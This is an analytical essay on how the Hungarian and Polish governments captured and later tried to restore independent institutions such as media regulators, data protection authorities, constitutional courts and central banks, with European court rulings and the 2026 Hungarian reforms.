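None of this depended on proof that the Council wanted to silence a critic. Visegrad Insight's *Orbán Lost Licence to Silence Hungarian Media* (2026) treats that motive as evident because the stated grounds were so minor. That inference is reasonable, but the Council could always reply that it had applied the law as written. This makes an automatic penalty useful to a captured regulator, because almost any station will eventually make two small mistakes and the regulator can choose how closely to check each station.

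The judgment came around the time the five-year extension would have expired. Hungary had to comply, and the Commission could ask for financial penalties if it did not, but neither compliance nor penalties could restore the five years of broadcasting the station had lost.

### The data protection supervisor

In September 2008, parliament elected András Jóri to a six-year term as data protection supervisor. He could investigate how anyone, including the government, handled personal data, after a complaint or on his own initiative. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal* notes that he conducted high-profile investigations into the government's own practices. He also sued state institutions and several governing-party politicians for defamation over a government consultation in 2011. He lost at least one of these cases on appeal, against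 the minister Tibor Navracsics (Hungarian government's *Tibor Navracsics wins lawsuit against Andras Jori in court of second instance*).

The law protected Jóri well against ordinary dismissal. Parliament could remove him only by a two-thirds vote and only on listed grounds: a conflict of interest, more than 90 days without performing his duties, false or missing asset declarations, or a criminal conviction. The coalition had the votes, but apparently none of these grounds applied. Instead, the Transitional Provisions declared that his term would end when the Fundamental Law took effect. He left office on 31 December 2011, almost three years early. The next day a new National Authority for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (NAIH) began work under Attila Péterfalvi. Parliament had chosen Jóri, but the prime minister chose Péterfalvi by recommending him to Hungary's president, who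 appointed him for nine years.

The government could cite a real reorganisation, and Jóri had himself proposed reforms to data protection supervision in 2011. But it knew that ending his term was legally risky. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, the Eötvös Károly Institute, a Hungarian research organisation, had warned the government that abolishing the office would lead to EU proceedings and a judgment against Hungary.

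### Why the EU Court objected to early removal

EU law at the time required data protection authorities to act "with complete independence". Hungary argued that this protected how a supervisor did the job but gave him no right to keep it. Nobody could give the new authority instructions, so in Hungary's view it made little difference who led it. The Court rejected this argument in *Commission v Hungary* (2014), case C-288/12. It held that freedom from instructions is necessary but does not by itself protect an authority from outside influence.

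The Court was mainly concerned with how the possibility of removal affects an official still in office. If a state could end a term whenever it wished, the official might avoid decisions that politicians would dislike, which the Court calls "prior compliance". The risk of this is enough to compromise independence, so the Commission did not have to show that Jóri had ever softened a decision or that the government had ever threatened him. An official exposed to such a threat also cannot appear impartial to the public. A state may therefore choose the length of the term, but it must then let the official serve the full term unless the existing rules on removal apply.

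The Court had already ruled against Germany for too much parliamentary accountability and against Austria for placing its data protection authority formally within the civil service (Peers, 2014). Both arrangements were unlawful even without an actual order to the authority. The Hungarian judgment extended this reasoning to how long an official stays in office. Jóri's successor had strong legal independence, but he had also seen how Jóri lost the job.

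Hungary's one good objection was that the hope of another term or another public post can also make an official compliant, just as fear of removal can, yet EU law allowed reappointment and later public posts. The Court did not answer this directly. Reappointment is decided at a date fixed in advance, while a reorganisation can come at any time. Even so, the argument supports a ban on re-election like the one for Constitutional Court judges, a ban that did not apply to Jóri's office.

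The Court accepted that states may reorganise their data protection authorities, but it did not accept reorganisation as a reason for ending a supervisor's term early. The new authority had essentially the same tasks as the old office and took over its open files. Hungary could have arranged for Jóri to complete his term during the transition. Hungary replied that he opposed the new model and had said he would not lead the new authority, but he had never officially resigned. If the Court had accepted reorganisation as a reason, a government could cut a supervisor's term short by renaming the office.

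Hungary also argued that the Court should not hear the case, because Hungary could not comply with an adverse ruling. Reinstating Jóri would have meant dismissing Péterfalvi before the end of his term, which was what the Commission said was unlawful in Jóri's case. The Court replied that how to comply was a separate question, and it refused Hungary's request to declare that the judgment did not affect Péterfalvi's position. Still, the argument points to a serious weakness in using fixed terms to protect independence, which is that they also protect the replacement after an unlawful removal.

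The Commission complained that the new law offered too many grounds for removing the head of the authority, and parliament amended it in April 2012. This was Hungary's only concession on tenure before the judgment, and it further strengthened Péterfalvi's position.

On 8 April 2014, when less than six months of Jóri's original term remained, the Court ruled that Hungary had broken EU law and ordered it to pay the costs of the case. It awarded Jóri nothing, since the case was between the Commission and Hungary, and left the remedy to Hungary, which did not reinstate him. Péterfalvi was still president of NAIH in September 2025, well after his first nine-year term had ended, according to a conference summary published by NAIH (2025).

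### The media authority after the 2026 election

The centre-right Tisza party won two-thirds of the seats in April 2026, and its leader, Péter Magyar, became prime minister in May. He called on several of Orbán's appointees, including Koltay, the head of the media authority, to resign by 31 May (AP's *Ministers take office in Hungary's first non-Orbán government in 16 years*), but Koltay did not. In late May, the government said it would place a budget commissioner at the NMHH and at the fund that ran public broadcasting. According to 24.hu, the authority replied that it saw no lawful way to do this, but the government went ahead.

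On 23 June parliament amended the media law by 145 votes to 39. Tisza and the far-right Mi Hazánk voted for the amendment, and Fidesz and KDNP voted against it (Népszava, *Elfogadta az Országgyűlés a médiatörvény módosítását, csak a Fidesz-KDNP képviselői nem támogatták*). One provision ended the terms of the Media Council's president and all its members on 27 June, the day after the law was published (Gondola, *Megszűnik a közmédia vezetőinek megbízatása*, 2026). Koltay remained head of the NMHH for a few more days. On 1 July Magyar announced on Facebook that Koltay had been dismissed at Magyar's proposal, about four years before the end of Koltay's term (Molnár, *Magyar Péter javaslatára felmentik az NMHH elnökét*, 2026). The announcement gave no reasons (Világgazdaság, *Magyar Péter egy Facebook-posztban közölte*, 2026).

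The same amendment reorganised public broadcasting and removed its managers. The Hungarian National Media Association objected that the new independent bodies should exist before the old leadership left, according to Origo's *Döntött a parlament* (2026). The Court made a similar point about transitional measures in Jóri's case. That 2014 judgment concerned data protection authorities, so it does not settle whether Koltay's removal was lawful. But its reasoning about prior compliance applies whether or not the official was a good one, and the next head of the NMHH also knows that a new majority can end a term by statute. Tisza's best defence is that one party alone had chosen Koltay's Council, which had unlawfully shut down a critical station. Letting him serve until 2030 would have left that party in control of broadcasting for the new parliament's entire term.

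On 22 September parliament elected Gábor Polyák, a media lawyer, as president of the Council by 132 votes to 52. It also elected three other Tisza candidates and one from Mi Hazánk, but rejected the Fidesz and KDNP nominees, even though a parliamentary committee had supported them (Népszava's *Megválasztották Polyák Gábort a Médiatanács elnökévé*). Fidesz had voted for every Tisza candidate except Polyák, and both parties walked out afterwards. The Mi Hazánk member, the only one nominated by the opposition, soon resigned (Origo's *Hivatalba lépett a Nemzeti Média- és Hírközlési Hatóság új elnöke*, 2026), and parliament replaced him with another Mi Hazánk candidate. The new Council is therefore less one-sided than the one elected in 2010, but the largest opposition party again has no member.

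Polyák told Népszava that how people vote must play no part in judging applications. He also said that one of his urgent tasks is to implement the EU's media freedom law, which the Orbán government had asked the Court of Justice to annul. He became head of the NMHH on 12 October, on the prime minister's proposal (ma.hu's *Pont került a végére, ki vezeti a médiahatóságot a következő években* (2026)). His term is five years instead of nine (Infostart's *Kinevezte helyetteseit a médiahatóság elnöke* (2026)), but it still runs until 2031, a year after the next regular election. A new majority large enough to amend the media law could end it early in the same way.

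## Poland, 2015–2023: capture without the votes to change the constitution

Poland's conservative party Law and Justice (PiS) won the parliamentary election of 25 October 2015, five months after its candidate, Andrzej Duda, had won the presidency. It had a majority in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, but could not amend the constitution. An amendment requires the votes of at least 307 of the 460 deputies and 51 senators, according to Super Express' *Marszałek Sejmu nie zgodził się na zespół PiS*. The governing coalition had only 228 deputies in May 2022, according to Central Banking's *Polish MPs confirm Glapiński for second term*.

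Fidesz could protect a measure from Hungary's Constitutional Court by writing it into the constitution. PiS could pass only ordinary laws, which Poland's Constitutional Tribunal could annul, so PiS needed control of the Tribunal before it could safely change much else. To gain that control, it used ordinary statutes and disputed appointments, and it refused to carry out judgments it disliked.

### Five seats on the Constitutional Tribunal

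The Sejm elects the Tribunal's 15 judges for single nine-year terms, so judges chosen by two or three different parliaments normally sit together. Five terms ended in late 2015, three just before the new Sejm first met and two just after.

The outgoing majority, led by the centrist Civic Platform, tried to fill all five seats. In June 2015 it passed a law with a special timetable for that year's nominations, and on 8 October, at its last session, the Sejm elected five judges. Duda swore in none of them. On 25 November the new Sejm declared, without citing any legal basis, that the five elections had no legal effect. It elected five judges of its own on 2 December, and Duda swore in four of them that night.

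The Tribunal ruled on the original elections the next day. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Xero Flor w Polsce sp. z o.o. v. Poland* (2021) sets out the Tribunal's reasoning. The Tribunal held that the Sejm in office when a seat falls vacant must elect the judge who fills it, because otherwise a parliament could elect judges to seats that would not be free for years. Each side had therefore elected some judges lawfully and others unlawfully.

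| Seats | When the previous terms ended | Lawful election | Who took the seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 6 November 2015, under the outgoing Sejm | 8 October | Judges elected on 2 December, admitted in December 2016 |
| Two | 2 and 8 December 2015, under the new Sejm | 2 December | Judges elected on 2 December, admitted in January 2016 |

PiS had a real grievance about two seats, and the ruling gave it both. But the Tribunal also held that Duda had to swear in the other three judges immediately, because the constitution lets the Sejm alone choose judges and a president who could refuse would share in that choice. Duda's office replied that he could not swear them in because he had already sworn in five others. On 9 December the Tribunal pointed out that filling the three seats a second time would give it 18 judges.

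The Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, admitted the two lawfully elected PiS judges in January 2016 and kept the other three out.

### The unpublished judgments and the change of president

PiS had meanwhile changed the Tribunal's procedure. On 22 December 2015, the Sejm passed an act, tabled a week earlier, that required at least 13 judges to hear most cases and a two-thirds majority to decide them. It also made the Tribunal hear applications in the order they arrived, so challenges to new laws would wait behind older cases.

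With the two new judges, the Tribunal had 12 members able to sit, one short of the new quorum. It could reach 13 only if Rzepliński admitted a judge he considered unlawfully elected or Duda swore in one he had refused. Otherwise, the quorum would have stopped the Tribunal from hearing most cases, including a challenge to the quorum itself. The judges declined to apply the provisions they were reviewing because, they reasoned, a rule cannot be both the basis and the subject of a decision. On 9 March 2016, a bench of 12 annulled the whole act.

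The prime minister refused to publish the judgment in the official journal, and Tribunal rulings take effect only when published there. In July parliament passed another law ordering the Tribunal's president to assign cases to every judge Duda had sworn in. The Tribunal annulled that provision in August, and the prime minister refused to publish that judgment too. The government published both judgments in June 2018, with a note claiming that the Tribunal had issued them unlawfully and that the laws concerned no longer applied.

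PiS had no lawful way to make Rzepliński admit the three judges, but his term ended on 19 December 2016. Parliament had just created the post of acting president, and on 20 December Duda appointed Julia Przyłębska to it, one of the two PiS judges with a valid seat. She admitted the three disputed judges the same day.

The judges' assembly then had to nominate candidates for the permanent presidency. It met on the day it was called, with one judge absent. Eight of the 14 judges present refused to vote and asked for a delay so that the fifteenth could attend, leaving only six to put forward candidates. Przyłębska nevertheless became president that month. In October 2017 a five-judge bench voted four to one to uphold the law that had seated the three judges. Two of the three sat on that bench, and one of them presided.

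The constitution remained hard to amend, but it could not protect the Tribunal because an ordinary majority elected the judges, the president had to swear them in, and the government had to publish their rulings. PiS would have gained more seats lawfully as other terms ended, so the three disputed seats mainly gave it control sooner. But because PiS had left the constitution unchanged, a series of rulings found its appointments unlawful. Opponents of the Tribunal could therefore cite Polish law against it, whereas Hungary's amended constitution gave its packed court a legal basis.

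### European judgments on the Tribunal

*Xero Flor* began with a company's complaint about compensation. The Tribunal panel that handled it included a judge elected to one of the three seats already filled in October 2015. On 7 May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that the company had not received a hearing before a "tribunal established by law".

The Court applies a three-step test in such cases, asking whether the appointment clearly broke national law, whether the breach concerned a fundamental rule of appointment, and whether the national courts effectively reviewed and remedied it. The Tribunal had largely answered the first two questions in its own rulings from 2015 and 2016. On the third, Poland could hardly argue that its courts had effectively reviewed and remedied the breach, since the disputed judges had helped to approve their own appointments.

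This was the first ruling by an international court that the Tribunal's composition was illegal, and it came more than five years after the crisis began (Grabowska-Moroz 2021). The ruling did not remove the judge, and the Court dismissed the company's claim for financial loss. The Tribunal later ruled that the European right to a fair trial was incompatible with Poland's constitution insofar as that right applied to the Tribunal. The justice minister had requested this later ruling in his other role as prosecutor general.

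The EU's court took longer to rule on the Tribunal. In July and October 2021, the Tribunal issued two judgments rejecting the EU court's authority over the independence of Polish judges. The European Commission sued over those judgments and added a complaint about the Tribunal's membership. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-448/23* (2025), the Court upheld every part of the action. It held that Poland could not use its constitutional identity to avoid complying with values it had freely accepted on joining the EU. It also found that the appointments of the three judges and of the Tribunal's president had broken fundamental Polish rules, so the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial court.

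This went further than *Xero Flor*, which concerned one panel. But the judgment came on 18 December 2025, about a year after any nine-year term begun in December 2015 would have ended and two years after PiS lost power. A former PiS prime minister called the ruling a "usurpation" that deprived Poland of its sovereignty, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025). A later section describes the difficulties in repairing the Tribunal and the other courts after 2023.

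### The Supreme Court

PiS copied Hungary's method when it turned to the Supreme Court. A law in force from 3 April 2018 lowered the judges' retirement age to 65, including for judges already serving. Those who had reached 65 had to leave on 4 July unless Duda let them stay. He did not have to follow any criteria or give reasons, and no court could review his decision. He could therefore choose which of the older judges to keep, which Hungary's rule had not allowed. The law affected almost a third of the court, including its First President, whose six-year term the constitution guaranteed.

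The Commission opened proceedings on 2 July 2018, two days before the retirements, according to IEU Monitoring. In the autumn it sued and asked the Court of Justice for an interim order reinstating the affected judges and barring Poland from replacing them until the Court had decided the case. While this request was pending, parliament passed a law on 21 November amending the disputed rules. The Court granted the request in full on 17 December, and Poland dropped the disputed changes that month (Kosc, 2019, *Poland's Supreme Court reform breaches EU law, the bloc's top court rules*).

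The Commission continued with the case to obtain a precedent. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-619/18* (2019) held that the law violated the principle that judges cannot be removed before their terms end. Poland gave much the same reasons as Hungary, whose aims the Court had accepted as legitimate in 2012. This time the Court applied the EU treaty's requirement of effective judicial protection instead of age discrimination law, and it seriously doubted that Poland's stated aims were the real ones, partly because a policy of equal retirement ages does not require giving the president unlimited discretion.

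The ECJ had less success with the Supreme Court's Disciplinary Chamber, which could punish judges. On 8 April 2020 it issued an interim order requiring Poland to suspend the chamber's power over disciplinary cases against judges, because the chamber's own independence was in doubt. In July 2021 the Constitutional Tribunal refused to recognise such orders as binding. The ECJ later imposed daily fines on Poland for disobeying an order, according to XYZ's *ECJ ruling*. The EU also suspended payments to Poland. The Independent reports that PiS had nonetheless established political control over both the Tribunal and the Supreme Court by 2023.

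Speed explains much of the difference between these outcomes. The Commission acted on the retirement age before the judges had left, and the Court's order covered both the judges and their replacements. The rulings on Hungary's judges had come too late to stop them being replaced. By the time either European court ruled on the Polish Tribunal's membership, the disputed judges had been deciding cases for more than four years.

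The retirement rule was also easy to reverse, because parliament only had to restore the old age limit for the judges to return to work. Correcting the Tribunal's membership would have meant removing sitting judges, swearing in the three judges from October 2015 and deciding what to do about every ruling the disputed judges had made. The government would also have lost a court that protected its other laws.

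The Tribunal's ruling of July 2021 gave the government a legal reason to disobey, but it can't fully explain the disobedience, because PiS already controlled the Tribunal in 2018 and still gave way on the retirement age. It probably cared less about the retirement age than about keeping control of the Tribunal and a means of disciplining judges. An external court can make a measure harder for a government to maintain, but it depends on that government to carry out the judgment.

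### The case against the central bank governor

PiS gained a sympathetic central bank governor without having to dismiss anyone. Adam Glapiński, who has known the PiS leader Jarosław Kaczyński for decades, became governor of the National Bank of Poland (NBP) in June 2016. The Sejm gave him a second six-year term in May 2022 by 234 votes to 223, when inflation had just passed 12%, as Central Banking reports. That term, his last, runs until June 2028, so he could stay in office throughout the next parliament, whoever won the election.

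On 6 September 2023, 39 days before that election, the bank's rate-setting council cut interest rates by 0.75 percentage points. Inflation was above 10%, according to a coalition deputy quoted in RMF24's *Adam Glapiński przed Trybunał Stanu?*. The council cut rates by another 0.25 points in October. The timing suggests a political motive but does not prove it.

Donald Tusk, the opposition leader, had promised during the campaign to remove Glapiński, and he became prime minister afterward. On 26 March 2024, deputies from his coalition filed a motion with 191 signatures to put Glapiński before the State Tribunal (Radio Zachód's *Do Sejmu trafił wstępny wniosek o postawienie prezesa NBP Adama Glapińskiego* gives the motion's text). The Tribunal is a separate court that tries senior officials for breaking the law and can remove them from office.

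The motion contained eight charges. The largest concerned the purchase of 144 billion zlotys of government and state-backed bonds in 2020 and 2021, which the deputies called indirect financing of the budget deficit. They said Glapiński lacked proper authority for these purchases and for interventions to influence the zloty's exchange rate. They also accused him of breaking the bank's policy guidelines, partly through the 2023 rate cuts, and of violating his duty to stay out of party politics.

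The remaining charges concerned his management of the bank. Wprost's *Osiem grzechów głównych Glapińskiego* reports the findings of the Sejm committee that investigated the motion. The committee found that Glapiński had announced a payment of 6 billion zlotys to the state from the bank's 2023 profit when the bank's own forecast showed a loss of at least 17.8 billion. It also found that he had obstructed members of the rate-setting council by editing minutes and restricting access to them, and had helped set up quarterly bonuses that he received regardless of performance.

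Glapiński rejects the charges and did not testify. Marta Kightley, then his deputy, argued in comments published by NBP that the rate-setting council or the management board had taken the decisions collectively, and that the bond purchases had prevented a slump during the pandemic. Krzysztof Szczucki, an opposition member of parliament, said that the bank, like other European central banks, had bought the bonds from investors on the secondary market, not directly from the state.

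The rate-setting council split, with six members signing a letter that condemned Tusk's plan and three asking Glapiński to explain his forecast of a large profit (Central Banking's *Polish MPC splits over legal process against governor*).

### The legal obstacles

The law on the State Tribunal made a governor easy to suspend. An absolute majority in the Sejm, with at least half the deputies present, could send an official to trial, and the vote itself suspended the official from office. A new government could therefore have suspended the governor before any court examined the charges.

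The Constitutional Tribunal blocked this route on 11 January 2024, a month after Tusk took office, in a case brought by PiS deputies. It ruled that an absolute majority could not suspend the governor and indicated that a trial should require three-fifths of the Sejm, or 276 deputies. In August it held that even the committee's investigation was unconstitutional, because the governing coalition held most of the committee's seats. Krystyna Pawłowicz, a former PiS deputy, read out the reasons. Gazeta Prawna's *TK do Sejmu* reports that the coalition refused to stop the investigation. A coalition deputy called the Tribunal a shield for PiS appointees. The new government had stopped publishing the Tribunal's judgments in March 2024, as PiS had done when Rzepliński led the court.

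The bank's support from outside Poland makes these rulings harder to dismiss as a captured court protecting a friendly governor. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Zaczyna się gra o NBP*, the European Central Bank and the European Commission have issued opinions that Poland's rules on the State Tribunal infringe the standards of central bank independence. The opinions support protecting the governor's office from easy suspension, but they don't settle whether Glapiński did what the deputies allege. The Sejm's own legal experts also had doubts about the motion, and the speaker at the time, Szymon Hołownia, attached their concerns when he forwarded it (TVP World's *Lower house speaker moves to put central bank chief before State Tribunal*). If the State Tribunal removed Glapiński, he might also be able to challenge his dismissal in the EU courts.

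On 9 October 2026, after working for more than two years and hearing 71 witnesses by Wprost's count, the committee upheld all eight charges. The speaker, Włodzimierz Czarzasty, planned a vote for the second half of November. Super Biznes' *Los prezesa NBP Adama Glapińskiego w rękach polityków* (2026) explains that the coalition can reach an absolute majority but not the three-fifths the Constitutional Tribunal requires, so a vote under the Tribunal's threshold would probably fail, and that Glapiński and the president would almost certainly treat a vote under the lower threshold as invalid. On 1 December Czarzasty ruled out a vote that month (Żuławnik, *Kiedy wniosek o Trybunał Stanu dla prezesa NBP?*, 2026). Two days later, Glapiński called the accusation "moronic" (Money.pl, *Trybunał Stanu dla prezesa NBP?*, 2026).

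The government could also put pressure on the bank through appointments to its management board. The law requires the board to have six to eight members besides the governor, and new members need the prime minister's signature. In May 2026 Tusk did not approve four candidates, and the board was due to fall to five members in early November. He signed four appointments just in time, according to Rzeczpospolita's *W Sejmie szykuje się głosowanie* (2026). If he had refused, he could have, without accusing anyone of an offence, raised doubts about the board's power to act.

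### Partisan governor or political attack

Supporters of a trial have arguments beyond the rate cut. The coalition deputy quoted by RMF24 cited Glapiński's visits to PiS headquarters and the interviews he gave a week before the election. The motion accused him of attributing patriotism to one party and encouraging people to vote for it. If these accusations are accurate, rules meant to keep politics out of the bank have protected a governor who acted politically. A Constitutional Tribunal whose membership PiS had unlawfully changed has also helped him.

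The governor's defenders answer that Tusk promised to remove him when no committee had yet examined the evidence, and that politicians from the governing parties then did most of the investigating. Michał Dybuła, chief economist of BNP Paribas in Poland, told Rzeczpospolita that foreigners could see an attempt to suspend the governor as an attack on the bank's independence. Another economist said that foreign investors would not study the domestic details. Investors may therefore react badly even when the case against a governor is justified, which protects bad governors as well as good ones.

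The strength of the case depends on the charge. A court can establish whether Glapiński misled the finance minister or altered minutes without deciding what interest rates should have been. The charges over bond purchases and rate cuts would require it to judge monetary policy itself and hold one person responsible for a group's decisions. A conviction on those charges would give later governors a reason to consider which party was likely to win the next election when voting on rates. A trial on only the first kind of charge would carry much less of that risk, but the coalition put all eight charges into one motion.

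## Undoing capture: Hungary in 2026 and Poland after 2023

Long terms and two-thirds rules protect whoever holds an office, including allies installed by a governing party. In May 2025, Hungary's Fidesz majority elected Péter Polt to the Constitutional Court and made him its president. Polt had once belonged to Fidesz and had been chief prosecutor since 2010. 444's *Lezárult a NER újabb fejezete* (2026) reports that people saw him as the party's shield. His 12-year term would have run until 2037, past the elections of 2030 and 2034.

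When a party wins an election against rivals who captured a court, it can let the judges finish their terms and govern under a court its rivals chose, or it can remove the judges using much the same methods its rivals did. Hungary's new government chose to remove the judges and had the votes to change the constitution, but Poland's new government did not have those votes.

### President Sulyok and the Seventeenth Amendment

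After Tisza's election victory, Prime Minister Péter Magyar gave several of Orbán's appointees until 31 May 2026 to resign. President Tamás Sulyok refused. A Fidesz majority had elected him in 2024, after he had served ten years as a Constitutional Court judge. Hungary's president has few powers, but he can delay a law with a veto or send it to the Constitutional Court. By 1 June the government had decided to amend the constitution to remove him, as Justin Spike reported for the Associated Press.

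Sulyok had already asked the Venice Commission for an opinion on 29 May, according to Infostart's *Vizsgálódik Magyarországon a Velencei Bizottság* (2026). He also asked the Constitutional Court whether parliament could end an official's term by constitutional amendment. No president had requested such an interpretation since the Fundamental Law took effect in 2012, as the law professor Nóra Chronowski notes in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026). According to the news site 444, a draft ruling in Sulyok's favour was ready.

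On 19 June, seven of the 15 judges asked to withdraw from the case, citing a conflict of interest. The Court needs two-thirds of its serving members to reach a decision (Kovács 2026, *Polt Péter és három másik alkotmánybíró megbízása is lejárt az Alaptörvény-módosítás miatt*). The remaining eight were two short, and Polt took the case off the agenda. The conflict was probably real, since the case also concerned the judges' own terms. But the withdrawals prevented the Court from ruling before parliament voted, and none of the seven had to say whether Sulyok was right.

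The government published the draft Seventeenth Amendment on 22 June and accepted comments for five days. Hungarian law requires at least eight days for ordinary bills, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026). Parliament passed the amendment on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, in a session that Fidesz boycotted, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* (2026). The same day, Sulyok's office announced that the Venice Commission would no longer treat his request as urgent and would discuss it in October, according to Népszava's *A Velencei Bizottság a korábban jelzett sürgős helyett csak rendes eljárási menetben* (2026).

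One clause of the amendment ended President Sulyok's term the day after the amendment took effect. According to Insight Hungary's *Hungarian parliament approves constitutional amendment to remove president* (2026), Sulyok had five days to sign the amendment or refer it to the Constitutional Court, and Magyar said he would start impeachment proceedings if Sulyok chose the Court. The Fundamental Law allows such a referral only for a fault in procedure. Sulyok signed under protest on 18 July, saying that the amendment complied with the letter of the law and left him no choice. Telex's *Hungarian president signs amendment to Fundamental Law ending his mandate* (2026) reports that he said the presidency was now subservient to the executive and no longer a check on it.

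Tisza then nominated András Baka, the Supreme Court president whom Fidesz had removed in 2012, and he was in office by September. He may serve until a new constitution takes effect, but for no more than five years. At 73, he is over the age limit that the same amendment sets for Constitutional Court judges.

The amendment also changed many of the rules Fidesz had used to bind its successors. According to OSW, parliament can now regulate taxation and public finances, among other subjects, by ordinary majority. The Budget Council lost its veto over the budget. The Constitutional Court regained full power to review tax and budget laws, and its judges regained the right to elect their president. New judges serve nine years, down from 12.

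### The judges who left the Constitutional Court

News reports disagree about how many judges the amendment removed. Infobae's *El Parlamento de Hungría elige 5 nuevos miembros independientes* (2026), a report from the Spanish agency EFE, says that five judges had to leave because they were over 70. Only four had to leave for that reason. The amendment removed a fifth judge by another route, and a sixth left in the ordinary way.

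| Judge | Left | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Csaba Hende | July 2026 | New 12-year limit on serving in parliament |
| Péter Polt, Mária Haszonicsné Ádám, Miklós Juhász, Zoltán Lomnici | 1 September 2026 | Restored age limit of 70 |
| Ágnes Czine | Mid-November 2026 | End of her normal term |

Hende, a former Fidesz defence minister, lost his seat on the Court because he had served more than 12 years as an MP. The amendment bars anyone with 12 years' service from standing for parliament again. A judge who can no longer be elected to parliament loses his seat, as ma.hu's *Lejárt az Alkotmánybíróság elnökének és három alkotmánybírónak a megbízatása* (2026) explains.

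Parliament filled Hende's seat on 27 July, eight days after Sulyok's term ended. It elected Pál Sonnevend, a professor of constitutional law, by 138 votes to 6 (ta3, *Maďarsko má nového ústavného sudcu. Nominanta Tiszy zvolili poslanci, Fidesz hlasovanie bojkotoval*, 2026). Critics compared the fast procedure to Orbán's methods (HRT, *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda*, 2026). Fidesz boycotted the vote because it did not accept that Hende's term had lawfully ended, although the Fidesz politician Tibor Navracsics called Sonnevend an excellent candidate. On 15 September parliament elected five more judges, including Chronowski, by 137 votes to 6, again without Fidesz (444, *Alkotmánybíróvá választották a Tisza öt jelöltjét*, 2026).

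The judges elected Sonnevend president of the Court on 2 November by 11 votes to 1, with two abstentions, according to Infostart's *Patyi András is kapott voksot az Alkotmánybíróság elnökválasztásán* (2026). Tisza's majority had elected only six of the judges, so at least five of Sonnevend's votes came from judges elected before 2026, which is some evidence that he has support beyond the judges Tisza chose.

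Tisza will probably still choose most of the Court. EFE expects five more of the older judges to reach 70 by 2028. If they do, Tisza's two-thirds majority could elect at least ten of the 15 judges before the next regular election, for terms lasting well beyond it.

### The Court's refusal to review the amendment

Fidesz challenged the Seventeenth Amendment before the Constitutional Court, along with the Sixteenth, which parliament had adopted in June. In 2013 Fidesz had itself limited the Court's review of constitutional amendments to questions of procedure. The Court applied that limit in August 2026 and rejected all the petitions. At the time, Sonnevend was the only judge Tisza had elected.

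The petitioners argued that the Court should first decide whether the disputed clauses were constitutional rules at all. A constitution normally contains general rules, but a clause that ends one president's term applies once and to one person. The majority replied that it could not judge a clause's generality, purpose or retroactive effect without examining its content, which the Fundamental Law did not allow.

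Polt, who was about to lose his own seat, dissented. He accepted that the majority's reading was possible, but thought the Court had to establish that parliament was really exercising its power to amend the constitution before the limit on review applied. He relied partly on the December 2012 ruling, in which the Court had not accepted parliament's label for the Transitional Provisions. He also cited a 2016 ruling in which the Court had developed the idea of Hungary's constitutional identity in a dispute about EU law. In both cases, he said, the judges had adapted their doctrine because the constitution needed effective protection.

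Tímea Drinóczi, a constitutional lawyer writing for Verfassungsblog, objects that the 2012 ruling resisted Fidesz while the 2016 ruling helped entrench its system. Polt's argument also has a simpler problem. Parliament passed the Transitional Provisions separately from the Fundamental Law, which gave the Court a reason to ask whether they were part of it. But Parliament wrote the Seventeenth Amendment directly into the text, by the required majority.

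Some judges in the majority disliked the result. András Patyi, who later stood against Sonnevend for the presidency, wrote that as a scholar he found parts of the amendments constitutionally doubtful, but as a judge he had no power to review them. Ildikó Marosi Hörcherné compared the speed of Tisza's amendments with that of Fidesz's in 2011.

Judges elected to the Court under Fidesz declined to help Sulyok in June and to save four of their colleagues in August, which does not fit the view that they simply obeyed the party. They may have followed their own precedent consistently, or adjusted to a new government that could amend the constitution whenever it liked. The August rulings fit either explanation. Fidesz got no help from a rule it had written assuming it would hold the constitutional majority.

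### The dispute over the removals

Magyar's government calls the amendment a constitutional "reset", according to OSW. It argues that even a two-thirds majority could not carry out its programme while officials from the previous system could obstruct it. Its supporters add that these officials were never independent, so removing them did not reduce anyone's independence.

In spring 2025 Sulyok signed the Fifteenth Amendment without comment, although it let a minister suspend the citizenship of dual citizens and gave Fidesz a constitutional basis for banning the Budapest Pride march. He asked the Court to limit parliament's amending power only when his own job was at risk, which is a good reason to doubt that he was an impartial guardian of the constitution. Chronowski made this case against him two months before parliament elected her to the Court.

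Her defence of the method is weaker. She accepts that the clause had a clear target but argues that it was not tailor-made legislation in the usual sense. Such laws, she says, disguise their target behind a general rule, and parliament was free to elect Sulyok again. But a removal is no less personal because its target is openly acknowledged. She also points out that the Fundamental Law already contained clauses ending the terms of Baka and the data protection supervisor András Jóri. European courts found both removals unlawful, so these precedents count more against her argument than for it.

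Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) accepts that the government had a mandate to reverse Fidesz's stacking of state institutions, but objects to the lack of due process and the five-day consultation. It compares the new age limit to the retirement rule Fidesz imposed on judges in 2011. Amnesty International Hungary called Sulyok "unworthy of his office" (quoted in Daily Maverick, 2026) but, according to bne IntelliNews, held that impeachment was the proper way to remove him.

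Fidesz denies that anything needed correcting. In Infostart's *Hidvéghi Balázs* (2026), Fidesz MP Balázs Hidvéghi called the removals political revenge. He said the government had used retroactive rules aimed at particular people because it had no lawful way to remove them. Parliament could have impeached Sulyok if he had broken the law, and Hidvéghi argues that the lack of an impeachment shows he had not.

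But the Constitutional Court conducts impeachments, and in June 2026 Polt led it and Fidesz majorities had elected its judges. Sulyok himself said that impeachment requires a proven, intentional breach of the Fundamental Law, and signing bad laws and keeping quiet is not obviously such a breach. Impeachment would therefore probably have left him in office, and the public would have learned little about whether he had done his job. This answers Amnesty's objection better than Human Rights Watch's, because the Court's membership did not prevent the government from consulting for more than five days.

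### How restoring independence differs from capture

Fidesz also claimed in 2010 that voters had given it a mandate to rebuild the state, so good intentions are no way to tell a restoration from a capture. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) take a more practical test from the Venice Commission. Removing protected officials can be acceptable if the government justifies it clearly, consults widely, acts proportionately and creates independent procedures for choosing their successors. The three are lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which had opposed many of Fidesz's removals.

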